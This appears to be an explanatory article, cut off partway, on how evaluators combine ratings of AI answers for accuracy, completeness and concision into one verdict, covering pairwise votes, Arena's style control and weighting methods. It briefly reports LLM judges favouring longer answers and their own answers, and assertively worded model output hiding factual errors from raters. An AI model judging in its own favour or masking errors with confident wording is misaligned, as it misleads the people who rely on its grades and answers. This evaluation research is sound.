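# Combining accuracy, concision and completeness into one verdict on AI answers

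## From ratings on three criteria to one verdict

Evaluators of AI answers judge how well a system, now usually a large language model, responds to people's questions. They often rate each answer separately on several qualities, called criteria. Three common criteria are accuracy, completeness and concision. Accuracy is how far the statements in an answer are true. Completeness is how much of what the answer should contain is there, and concision is how little it contains beyond what the asker needs.

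A hospital that has to buy one product, or a developer that has to release one version of a model, eventually wants the ratings combined into a single verdict, which may be a score, a ranking or a statement that "A is better than B". Researchers disagree about how to make the series of choices this takes, and some think the ratings should not be combined at all.

Whether the raters are people or machines, someone still has to combine the ratings on each criterion into one verdict. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 conference papers on text generation and found that 46% of those from 2025 used an LLM judge (a language model that grades answers in place of a person) and 43% used human raters. Only 16% of that year's papers checked the judge against people.

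### What each criterion measures

*Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023) gives unusually clear definitions of the three criteria. Ten physicians compared pairs of summaries, one by a medical expert and one by the language model GPT-4. For each pair, they said which summary captured the important information more completely, which had less false information, and which had less unimportant information.

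Van Veen and colleagues equate completeness with recall and correctness with precision, two terms from information retrieval. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, write both as fractions:

- precision = claims in the answer that the evidence supports ÷ all claims in the answer
- recall = reference facts that the answer covers ÷ all reference facts

Because their denominators differ, precision and recall need different inputs. A checker can compute precision from the answer and a source of evidence. Recall also needs a list of what a good answer should contain, and somebody has to decide what goes on it, so a completeness score already depends on a judgment of what is important. Jafari and colleagues retrieve documents on the question, have a language model extract the facts, rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance and for centrality to the topic, and can then keep only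 the highest-rated ones. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, have human annotators verify the list for each of 1,813 questions. They sort its contents into three tiers, from what a correct answer must contain down to helpful background. Some of their lists are flexible, so two answers to a question about which dishes use a certain ingredient can name different dishes and be equally complete.

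Concision has no standard formula. The natural one would be the share of the content that the asker needs, but measuring that share requires another judgment. Many evaluators settle for counting words or characters.

The criteria also overlap, because a false statement about a required fact counts against both accuracy and completeness. Chen and colleagues designed what they call a completeness benchmark to measure accuracy partly as well. They give 1 point for each required item that an answer meets, half a point for a partial match, nothing for an omission and −2 for a contradiction, and they count each contradiction as two items in the denominator. If there are ten required items of equal importance, a cautious answer that gets six right and omits four scores 6/10, or 0.60. A bolder answer that gets seven right and contradicts three scores (7 − 6)/(7 + 6), or about 0.08, although its plain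 recall is higher.

### When the criteria conflict

A longer answer can cover more, but each added sentence could be wrong and gives the reader more to read. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on accuracy in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and varied only the requested length. About 94.5% of the factual statements were correct at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500 words. For descriptions of 140 things other than people, accuracy fell less, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

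The researchers found that accuracy dropped mainly because the model ran out of facts it could state reliably. The drop was larger when the model kept writing about one topic than when it covered several. Early errors did not seem to cause later ones, because when the researchers planted a false fact in the first sentence, the sentences after it were about as accurate as before (91.2% against 90.8%). The amount of preceding text did not matter either.

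If the number of statements grows in proportion to the words, a difference of four percentage points means that the 500-word biography contains nearly five times as many true statements as the 100-word one, and between eight and nine times as many false ones. Whether the longer biography is better depends on what the reader will do with it. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and a newer one would probably run out of reliable facts later, so the exact numbers matter less than the reason accuracy falls with length.

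Longer answers are sometimes barely more complete. Jafari and colleagues compared six models, most of them small, on open questions from 38 topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims per reference fact and GPT-4o-mini about five. Gemini's answers covered 44.4% of the reference facts, compared with 42.6% for GPT-4o-mini, but the evidence supported only 28.6% of Gemini's claims, compared with 38.6% of GPT-4o-mini's. The researchers saw no such trade-off among the other four models, which wrote less.

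Sometimes the criteria don't conflict. The physicians in the study by Van Veen and colleagues rated GPT-4's summaries higher overall than the experts' on all three criteria, except on concision for radiology reports, and the two sets of summaries were about the same length. In *Quantifying Human-Perceived Answer Utility in Non-factoid Question Answering* (Cambazoglu, Baranova and colleagues, 2021), 12 people rated answers to their own questions on 12 qualities. For questions that called for more than a single fact, ratings of completeness and brevity (freedom from redundant information) had a correlation of +0.50.

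This is probably because weak answers tend to be weak on every criterion. About a third of the search-engine answers in that study were low-quality snippets that the researchers used as a last resort. When such snippets are mixed with good answers, ratings on the criteria will rise and fall together. The criteria conflict when competent systems differ mainly in how much they write, which is also when people most want a verdict.

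### One label, several definitions

Before combining scores, it helps to know what each one measures, and the label often doesn't make this clear. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, read 165 papers on text generation and found that they used 204 names for qualities of text but measured only 71 distinct qualities. "Accuracy" and "correctness" each referred to four different qualities. In 279 of 478 evaluations, the paper didn't define the quality being measured.

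In *HELPSTEER*, a widely used dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had annotators rate answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They define correctness as including all pertinent facts without errors, which combines accuracy and completeness. Verbosity is the amount of detail, which they measure by counting characters when they compare models automatically.

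The successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), explicitly merges accuracy and completeness into one attribute, which its annotation guidelines call "Correctness/Completeness". A 4 requires that nothing is false and no necessary detail is missing. An answer can get a 2 either for mixing true and false information or for leaving out details. Annotators tick separate boxes for incorrect information and for missing key information, but they give a single score. They therefore trade accuracy against completeness before anyone applies a formula, and nobody has written down the rule they use.

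The guidelines divide concision among three attributes. Irrelevant information counts against correctness, repetition counts against coherence, and wordiness is rated under verbosity, which runs from 0 (succinct) to 4 (verbose), with neither end treated as better. One worked example is a yes-or-no question about a paragraph. The bare answer "No" gets 0 for verbosity and 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same meaning gets 2 for verbosity and 3 for helpfulness. Both get 4 for correctness. On another question, the fuller answer might well be rated more helpful. In *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*, a template for recording how an evaluation was done, Shimorina and Belz (2021) call this type of criterion a "feature", meaning that more of it may be better or worse depending on the context.

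Other instruments rate the criteria separately. The PDQI-9, a questionnaire for rating clinical notes, has separate items for "accurate", "thorough" and "succinct". According to *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, an accurate note is free of incorrect information and a thorough one covers every issue important to the patient. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues also rate correctness and completeness separately, but they group both under "honesty" and put non-redundancy under "comprehensibility", so a truthful answer that leaves things out loses marks for honesty.

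### The table of ratings and the steps to a verdict

Whatever the labels, each rating belongs to one system, question, rater and criterion, so a full set of ratings fills a four-way table. Some tables are nearly full, as in Van Veen and colleagues' study, where physicians in the same specialty all rated the same 100 items per task. Others, such as HelpSteer2's, are mostly empty. It used about 1,000 annotators, with at least three for each answer, and any two of them seldom rated the same answers. With so little overlap, it is harder to tell whether a low rating comes from a harsh rater or a weak answer.

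To get a verdict from the table, an evaluator collects the ratings, puts them on a common scale, and combines them across criteria, raters and questions. How the evaluator does each step can change the verdict.

How people are asked to judge texts may also affect the ranking. Popp and colleagues compared texts by four language models using four quantitative methods, including direct scoring and pairwise choice. All four methods ranked GPT-4 first and Mistral last. Pairwise choice put Luminous-Base second and Llama 2 third, while the other three methods put Llama 2 second and Luminous-Base third. Each method had only five participants, so this difference could be due to chance.

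Putting ratings on a common scale can involve judgment as well as arithmetic. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 converts a rating from 1 to 5 into a number from 0 to 1. But a verbosity rating must also be reversed to represent concision, and simple reversal assumes that the shortest answer is always the best. An evaluator who thinks the ideal length lies in the middle of the scale would score the same answers differently.

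Combining the criteria within each answer and then averaging across answers can also give a different result from averaging first. The order makes no difference with plain averages and a full table, but it does with other rules, such as the F1 score that Jafari and colleagues use. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it always lies between them. For biographies by one small Llama model, average precision is 8.0% and average recall is 5.0%. The harmonic mean of those averages is about 6.2%, but the reported F1 is 4.0%, lower than either average. That fits a calculation that computes F1 for each answer and then averages the scores, because an answer with no recall scores zero however precise it is.

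Averaging ratings assumes an interval scale, on which the step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as the step from 1 to 2. The steps must be equal because an average lets a step gained in one rating cancel a step lost in another. An ordinal scale fixes only the order of its levels, so it shows that a 4 is better than a 3 but not how much better.

Suppose one system gets ratings of 3 and 3 and a rival gets 4 and 1. The averages are 3.0 and 2.5. Now suppose the top mark represents a big leap in quality, so that the levels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are really worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6. The levels keep their order, but the rival now leads by 3.5 to 3.0. If one system's share of ratings at or above each level is always at least as large as the other's, any spacing between the levels gives the same winner, or at worst a tie. If each system has the larger share at or above some level, the winner depends on the spacing.

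Studies treat ordinal ratings inconsistently. Cambazoglu and colleagues use rank correlations because their data are ordinal. Wang and colleagues also call the HelpSteer2 ratings ordinal, yet report a mean helpfulness of 2.8655. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, a comparison of seven products that write up medical consultations, adds ten five-point ratings, including accuracy, completeness and succinctness, into a total out of 50. This total gives a point for succinctness the same weight as a point for accuracy. Five of the seven products had median totals of 45.5 or more, close enough together that different weights could change their order.

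### Three invented systems

The following sections use one invented example. Three raters each judge three systems' answers to the same 20 questions on all three criteria, which makes 540 ratings. The table gives the mean scores, calculated under the interval assumption, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| System | Accuracy | Concision | Completeness | Equal-weight mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
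| Terse | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.733 |
| Thorough | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.717 |
| Balanced | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.700 |

With equal weights, Terse ranks first, though it leaves out more than half of what its answers should contain. The gap between first and last is 0.033, less than a seventh of one step on a five-point scale. Some other defensible rules put Thorough first, and others put Balanced first.

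There are four main views on what to do with such a table. Some would set it aside and have raters judge whole answers against each other, without a formula. Others would multiply each score by a weight for its importance and add up the results. This rule is compensatory, because strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. A third group prefers non-compensatory rules, with floors or vetoes, so that a system that is too often wrong can't make up for it by being concise. The fourth view is that the ratings may not support a single ranking, and that an honest report will leave some pairs of systems unranked.

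Much of the dispute is about three questions. Does the choice among reasonable rules change the winner often enough to matter? When two raters disagree, has one of them made a mistake, or do they want different things from an answer? How many questions and raters are needed to distinguish a gap of 0.033 from chance?

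## The case for one overall judgment by the rater

The simplest way to get an overall verdict is to ask the rater which answer is better, or how good each one is. The rater reads whole answers and doesn't score accuracy, completeness and concision separately.

The main argument for having the rater make one overall judgment is that the value of one quality depends on the others. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the answer wrongly says yes. Adding three paragraphs of correct detail about doses would make that answer more complete but no better, and perhaps worse, because the detail could make the mistake more convincing. The same paragraphs could be useful after a correct "no", so no fixed weight for completeness suits both cases.

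How much an answer should include also depends on the question. A bare "No" can be the best answer to a yes-or-no question, as in HelpSteer2's example, but one word can't explain how vaccines work. A competent reader adjusts for this while reading, whereas a formula would need a term for every such case.

Comparing two answers is also easier than scoring either one. To give an answer 3 out of 5, a rater needs an idea of what a 3 is that stays the same from the first answer to the hundredth. A rater comparing two answers needs only the answers themselves, and any harshness affects both equally.

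One overall judgment can also be less work. Three raters who compare every pair of answers from Terse, Thorough and Balanced on 20 questions make 180 choices, but they would make 540 ratings if they scored each answer separately for accuracy, concision and completeness. The saving disappears with more systems, because ten systems form 45 pairs. Large evaluations therefore usually collect votes on only a sample of the possible comparisons.

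### From choices to a ranking

To turn such choices into a ranking, evaluators usually fit the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each system one positive number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Suppose Thorough has a strength of 3, Balanced 2 and Terse 1. The model predicts that readers will choose Thorough over Balanced 60% of the time (3/5), Balanced over Terse 67% (2/3) and Thorough over Terse 75% (3/4). Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 30, 20 and 10 would give the same predictions.

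In practice, the evaluator has the votes but not the strengths, so a program searches for the strengths that make those votes most probable. *VisionArena* (2024) describes this as a logistic regression. The formula above equals 1 / (1 + e^−(α − β)), where α and β are the natural logarithms of a and b.

An average win rate is simpler than a Bradley-Terry fit, but it depends on which opponents a system meets. Suppose Thorough meets only Balanced and wins 30 votes of 50, while Balanced also meets Terse and wins 200 votes of 300. Balanced wins 63% of its votes overall and Thorough 60%, although readers preferred Thorough when they saw the two together. The Bradley-Terry fit gives Thorough, Balanced and Terse strengths of 3, 2 and 1, which puts Thorough first. It also predicts how Thorough would do against Terse, although the two never met.

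Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is the best-known leaderboard of this kind. Visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Arena ranks models by a rescaled Bradley-Terry strength rather than average win rate. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fit their ratings the same way in *RSI Arena*. On their scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of the votes between the two, and Thorough would lead Balanced by 70 points.

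The model gives each system a single strength score, so it cannot represent a cycle of preferences. If readers preferred Thorough to Balanced, Balanced to Terse and Terse to Thorough, each by 60 votes to 40, the best fit would give all three the same strength, so the scores would not reflect these preferences.

### The precedent in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation faced the same choice almost twenty years ago. At their annual workshop, judges had been giving each translated sentence two marks from 1 to 5, one for adequacy and one for fluency. Adequacy, which is close to completeness, was how much of the meaning of a reference translation the sentence expressed, and fluency was how well it read. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) compared these marks with two kinds of ranking. Judges ranked up to five translations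 of a sentence from best to worst, and did the same for single phrases within sentences. More than 100 people put in 330 hours of work.

| Type of judgment | Agreement between judges (kappa) | Agreement of a judge with himself or herself (kappa) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy mark | 0.226 | 0.468 | 26 seconds for both marks |
| Fluency mark | 0.250 | 0.537 | 26 seconds for both marks |
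| Ranking of sentences | 0.373 | 0.623 | 20 seconds |
| Ranking of phrases | 0.540 | 0.738 | 11 seconds |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Two judges gave the same fluency mark 40% of the time, and chance alone would produce 20%, so kappa is (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 0.25.

The researchers attributed the poor figures to a lack of instructions. Nobody had told the judges how much lost meaning or how many grammatical errors separated one mark from the next, so many made up their own rules or used the marks to rank the translations. The adequacy and fluency marks were also so closely correlated that the researchers doubted whether people could tell the two qualities apart. A year later, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2008) reported in *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation* that the workshop had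 dropped both scales because they were slow and inconsistent. The workshop kept the two kinds of ranking and added a yes-or-no question about whether a phrase was acceptable.

This is better evidence for comparing texts than for judging them as wholes. When sentence ranking replaced marks, judges compared translations instead of scoring them, and they also gave one judgment instead of two. When the researchers treated the old marks as rankings, agreement rose only to 0.281 for fluency and 0.307 for adequacy, so something else must account for the rest of the gain. But no judges ranked translations on adequacy alone, so the results don't show whether asking a second question had lowered agreement.

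Agreement was highest on the narrowest task, ranking phrases. One reason, according to Koehn (2007) in *Evaluating Evaluation*, is that long sentences are hard to rank because different systems make errors in different parts of them. A 500-word chatbot answer should be even harder to rank.

The organisers later replaced ranking too. In 2016 they tried direct assessment, in which a person scores one translation at a time against a reference, and in 2017 they made it the official method. This was a return to scores, but each translation now received a single score for its quality. *Direct Assessment* (2016) reports correlations between 0.92 and 0.997 with the ranking results across seven language pairs, so the change hardly affected the order of the systems. It also let the organisers hire crowdworkers to judge all the translations into English.

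### Errors that readers do not look up

An overall judgment can reflect only what the rater notices. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how much of an answer's quality such judgments capture. They collected 900 summaries, product descriptions and sets of how-to instructions, each written by a person or one of four language models. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error. A different group rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

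The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the request said lowered it much less, probably in part because the people marking errors were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google and the people giving overall ratings were not.

In a second experiment, the researchers added a hidden instruction that changed a model's tone. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table gives the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error.

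| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the version where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs for each version, so the rise in their error rate from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to two or three outputs and could be chance. The gap between the two groups is far too large to be chance. The crowdworkers' error rate was less than a tenth of the researchers' with assertive wording and more than half of it with cautious wording.

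These results are a problem for separate ratings too, because the crowdworkers were rating factual errors separately. They also rated a text as less factual when the researchers had paired it with the wrong request, although the request doesn't affect whether a statement is true. A bad general impression of the text had apparently lowered their accuracy ratings. Splitting the verdict into criteria therefore doesn't help much if nobody checks the facts.

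In one side result, crowdworkers who had checked a text for errors before rating its overall quality gave ratings that followed the errors more closely. As a remedy, an evaluator could keep the overall judgment and have raters check for errors first. The models in this study date from 2023, so the exact rates are out of date, but newer models' errors are probably harder to spot.

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, looked for the same pattern in people's choices between long answers. They assembled 1.3 million choices from existing collections and sampled 5,074 of them. Software scored both answers in each pair on nine aspects, and a logistic regression predicted people's choices from the differences in scores. Coherence had the largest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41). Conciseness had a weight of 0.17 and factuality only 0.05. The regression predicted 68%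 of the choices correctly, about as many as GPT-4o as a judge (69%).

The factuality scores came from an automatic checker, and a noisy measure gets a small weight however much people care about what it measures, so the result doesn't show that readers hardly care about truth. "Conciseness" here was the density of content words, which can be high in an answer full of unnecessary facts. Relevance had a negative weight, −0.31. The researchers suspect that wordy answers scored high on relevance and then lost, but regressions can also produce unexpected signs when the measures overlap, as relevance and completeness do.

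About 70% of the sample came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where an answer counted as preferred if it scored higher than one posted earlier. The voters may not have compared the two directly. Most were ordinary users, unlike the specialists in the 2026 ScholarQA-CS2 study of expert preferences.

Jahan and colleagues also tested three LLM judges for a bias towards longer answers. When GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice, it picked the longer answer 248 times and the shorter one 171 times. Gemini 2.5 Flash was similar, at 248 to 184, and Llama 4 Scout was closer to even, at 232 to 199. The judges also produced cycles among three answers to the same question, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama and 15.3% for Gemini. These are older models, but Arena (2026) found more recently that LLM judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people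 do.

### Correcting for length and style

Defenders of overall judgment have a reply to some of this. If readers favour long or heavily formatted answers, an evaluator can estimate the size of that effect and subtract it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how Arena does so. They add terms for style to the Bradley-Terry regression. With length alone, it becomes

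log-odds that A beats B = (α − β) + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the difference in length by the total length makes it proportional, so answers of 520 and 500 words count as nearly equal in length and answers of 40 and 20 words as very different. The program estimates γ, the effect of length, together with the strengths.

Suppose Thorough writes 400 words and Balanced writes 200, so the fraction is 1/3. Suppose also that readers choose Thorough 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.405. If γ is 0.9, length accounts for 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 of that. The remaining 0.105 means Thorough would win about 53% of votes if the answers were equally long.

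The estimate of γ depends on lengths varying from one pair of answers to the next. If Thorough and Balanced were the only systems, and Thorough always wrote exactly twice as much, any value of γ would fit the votes equally well.

Arena's version also has terms for headers, bold text and lists. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) puts the underlying question as "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?" When Arena introduced the adjustment in 2024, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Huang and colleagues note that the adjusted ranking has been Arena's default since May 2025. A rival leaderboard also has style control, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

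Huang and colleagues' experiment shows how much difference the adjustment can make. Ten AI agents each trained the same base model to be a chat assistant. Visitors then compared the resulting models blind, with each other and with the version trained by NVIDIA, the base model's developer. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. It won 57% when the lengths were nearly equal and 81% when one answer was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Before the adjustment, NVIDIA's version led the best agent-trained model by 1,182 points to 1,161. Afterwards the two were almost level, at 1,094 and 1,095.

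Correcting votes for length can remove credit for completeness, because longer answers may also be more complete. Suppose readers care only about completeness and longer answers always cover more. The longer answers win, the regression attributes their advantage to length, and the model that wrote them loses credit for the completeness readers liked. Now suppose the extra words are padding and readers are simply impressed by length. The votes and lengths could be the same as before, so the regression would make the same correction, but it would remove a bias only in this second case.

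Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may go along with real quality, as when a reasoning question needs a worked explanation, and they propose randomised trials to separate the two. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) offers some evidence that voters do respond to content. It reports a significant correlation, across about 7,000 votes on answers from search-based systems, between people's preferences and the number of important facts in an answer.

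In the second round of the experiment by Huang and colleagues, each agent received the votes on its model and trained it further. The median answer from the model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had trained grew from 61 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to 508. Its rating, adjusted for length, had been 207 points below that of NVIDIA's version, and the gap shrank to 35. If the adjustment had removed the whole effect of length, and only length had changed, the gap should have stayed about the same. Either the longer answers were better, which is easy to believe of a model that had been writing so little, or the adjustment was too small.

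Factors other than length also mattered. Another model gained 98 points with answers of about the same length as before, and the best agent-trained model cut its median answer from 519 to 305 tokens and kept its place. The size of the correction was also uncertain. The estimated effect of length was 0.17 in the first round and 0.39 in the second, with wide, overlapping margins of error.

Correcting for an answer's position is much easier to defend than correcting for its length, because nobody wants an answer for its position, but people often have good reasons to want a longer one. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a new kind of vote in which people favoured whichever answer was on the left, and Arena added a term to the regression to remove the effect.

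An adjusted rating can also differ from what readers chose. In extra votes after the second round, NVIDIA's version beat the best agent-trained model 39 times and lost 18, while their adjusted ratings were almost the same (1,054 and 1,061). Some of those votes involved web search, which the ratings exclude, but NVIDIA's version was also clearly ahead in the unadjusted ratings. An analyst who calls the two models roughly equal has to decide that part of the readers' preference shouldn't count. That weakens the original argument for overall judgment, which was that readers could be trusted to weigh the qualities themselves.

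Statistical control of style does not correct for a false claim in a short, plain answer. Arena acknowledged in July 2026 that its voters may miss factual errors because checking claims is slow, and it added an optional ranking that measures accuracy directly. Software extracts the checkable claims from both answers, estimates the probability that each claim is true, and compares the two answers' averages. The answer with the higher average wins a second contest, by a margin that depends on the difference. An answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful one and beats a false one.

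After checking more than two million claims, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between a model's factuality and its popularity with voters. Its new ranking gives each model a single strength score, fitted to both the votes and the factuality results, which are weighted 75% and 25%. In *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), Arena says it did not give factuality more weight because a long answer that is 90% true is usually more useful than a very short one that is entirely true, except when the stakes are extremely high. But the 25% weight applies to every question, and users of the leaderboard cannot change it.

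## The case for separate scores added with weights

Arena's users can see the 25% weight on factuality, though they can't change it. When a rater gives one overall judgment, nobody else can see the weights behind it. Supporters of weighted addition want the weights written down, so that a hospital that disagrees with a developer's weights can substitute its own and recalculate the verdict without rereading the answers.

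Separate scores also show where a system is weak. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, against criteria that physicians had written for HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% of those for completeness, and a developer who saw only the overall score of 38.2% wouldn't know which to work on.

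### The additive model

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is the body of methods for choosing among options judged on several criteria. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave the first full account of it in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Its standard formula is

V = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ is an option's raw score on the first criterion, such as the share of its statements that are true. The value function v₁ converts that score into what it is worth, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight w₁ sets how much the criterion counts, and the weights usually add up to 1.

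Value functions can be curved. Going from 40% to 65% of the necessary content may matter far more to the asker than going from 65% to 95%, in which case the curve for completeness rises steeply and then flattens. For length, the curve can rise to an ideal and then fall. Many evaluators of AI answers add up the raw scores instead, which amounts to using a straight line for every criterion.

With straight lines, some verdicts are impossible. Terse and Thorough average 0.825 for accuracy and 0.675 for both concision and completeness. Balanced is lower on all three, at 0.80, 0.65 and 0.65. Whatever the weights, its total is therefore below the average of the other two totals, so it can't beat both. An evaluator who prefers Balanced to both needs either a curve or a rule other than addition.

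### When the scores can be added

Adding the scores is valid only if the criteria are preferentially independent, meaning that how a person trades some of them against each other does not depend on the levels of the rest. This condition concerns preferences rather than data, so accuracy and completeness can satisfy it even if they rise and fall together across a set of answers.

Accuracy, completeness and concision don't satisfy this condition. In the earlier example of the two medicines, extra detail about doses could be worth its length after a correct answer but not after a wrong one. How much concision to give up for completeness therefore depends on accuracy.

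Adding weighted average scores can give two systems the same total even when only one of them produced a good answer. For example, two systems each answer two questions. The first gives one answer that is true and complete, and one that is false and covers nothing relevant. The second gives one answer that is true but covers nothing relevant, and one that addresses every required point but gets them all wrong. Both systems average 0.5 for accuracy and 0.5 for completeness, so if they are equally concise, they get the same total whatever the weights.

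The usual fix is to give credit for completeness only when the content is true. The second system's completeness then drops to 0, while the first system's stays at 0.5. The benchmark by Chen and colleagues also deducts points for contradictions. When only true content counts toward completeness, a false statement about a required fact lowers an answer's score twice, because it reduces accuracy and gets no credit for completeness. The evaluator should therefore choose a weight for accuracy that covers only the extra harm of saying something false instead of leaving it out.

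The concision score also needs a correction, because a blank answer contains nothing false or superfluous. If an evaluator gives it full marks for accuracy and concision and zero for completeness, its equal-weight mean is 0.667, not far below Balanced's 0.700. Analysts often handle such cases by setting a minimum that every option must reach before they add the scores.

### Why a weight needs a range

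Nobody can put a number on the importance of accuracy without knowing how much accuracy varies. Suppose a hospital decides that accuracy is twice as important as concision or completeness, and sets weights of 0.50 for accuracy and 0.25 for each of the others. Among the three systems, accuracy runs only from 0.75 to 0.90, so moving from the worst to the best adds 0.50 × 0.15, or 0.075, to the total. Completeness runs from 0.40 to 0.95 and adds 0.25 × 0.55, or about 0.138. Completeness therefore has nearly twice as much influence on the result as accuracy, although the hospital wanted accuracy to have twice as much as completeness.

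Parnell and Trainor (2009) note that a criterion's weight depends on both its importance and the range over which it varies, and that many analysts who don't know the theory consider only its importance.

In swing weighting, the evaluator's questions include the range of scores on each criterion. The evaluator asks the hospital to imagine a system with the worst level present on every criterion (0.75 for accuracy, 0.45 for concision and 0.40 for completeness), then to choose the criterion it would most like to raise to the best level present. Suppose it chooses completeness, which then gets 100 points. It thinks raising accuracy to 0.90 would be worth 60% as much and raising concision to 0.90 would be worth 20% as much, so they get 60 and 20 points. Dividing each criterion's points by the total of 180 gives weights of 0.556 for completeness, 0.333 for accuracy and 0.111 for concision.

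These weights apply to scores that run from 0 at the worst level present to 1 at the best. The table shows the three systems on that scale.

| System | Accuracy | Concision | Completeness | Total with equal weights | Total with the hospital's swing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| Balanced | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.455 | 0.411 | 0.413 |
| Thorough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.556 |

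Equal weights put Thorough second and Balanced third on the original scale. Rescaling swapped them, even though the ratings and weights stayed the same. Stretching each score to run from 0 to 1 enlarged the differences in accuracy the most, because accuracy had the smallest range. Equal weights on the new scale match weights of 0.62 for accuracy, 0.21 for concision and 0.17 for completeness on the old one. Equal weights therefore express a different judgment about what matters on each scale, and neither judgment is neutral.

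Thorough ranks first under the hospital's weights. But if the hospital thinks that going from 0.40 to 0.65 on completeness brings four-fifths of the benefit of the full swing, Balanced's completeness is worth 0.8 instead of 0.455. That raises Balanced's total to 0.605 and moves it into first place.

Rescaling without asking anyone about the swings causes a further problem when a new system enters. Suppose a fourth system matches Balanced on concision and completeness but has an accuracy of only 0.30. Equal weights on the rescaled scores correctly rank it last. But accuracy now ranges over 0.60 instead of 0.15, so the rescaled accuracy gap between Balanced and Thorough shrinks to a quarter of its previous size. Adding the lowest-ranked system therefore moves Thorough ahead of Balanced, by 0.583 to 0.577.

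Swing weights avoid this if the evaluator updates them. The swing in accuracy is now four times as large, so with a linear value function, accuracy should get 240 points instead of 60. The original three systems then keep the order they had under the hospital's weights.

### Where the weights come from

The most direct source of weights is expert judgment. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about women's health, has a rubric (a list of things an answer should or should not do) with 23 criteria. An answer gains 6 points if it meets one safety criterion and loses 5 if it doesn't, but it can lose only 1 point on a formatting criterion. The weights are meant to keep a well-formatted but dangerous answer from scoring well. This approach assumes that the experts know what the reader needs, which may be true of safety but is less obvious for concision. The experts' own answers averaged 94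 words, while typical model answers were 200 to 500 words long, and a patient may want more explanation than a busy clinician would give.

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, experts compare two criteria at a time and say how many times as important one is as the other. Suppose accuracy is three times as important as completeness, and completeness is twice as important as concision. Accuracy should then be six times as important as concision, and the weights are 6/9 for accuracy, 2/9 for completeness and 1/9 for concision.

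People's answers are often less consistent than this. *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) explains how AHP handles the inconsistency. The analyst arranges the ratios in a square matrix and uses its principal eigenvector, scaled to add up to 1, as the weights. These weights reproduce the ratios if they agree perfectly, and otherwise give a compromise. A consistency ratio measures the disagreement and should not exceed 0.1.

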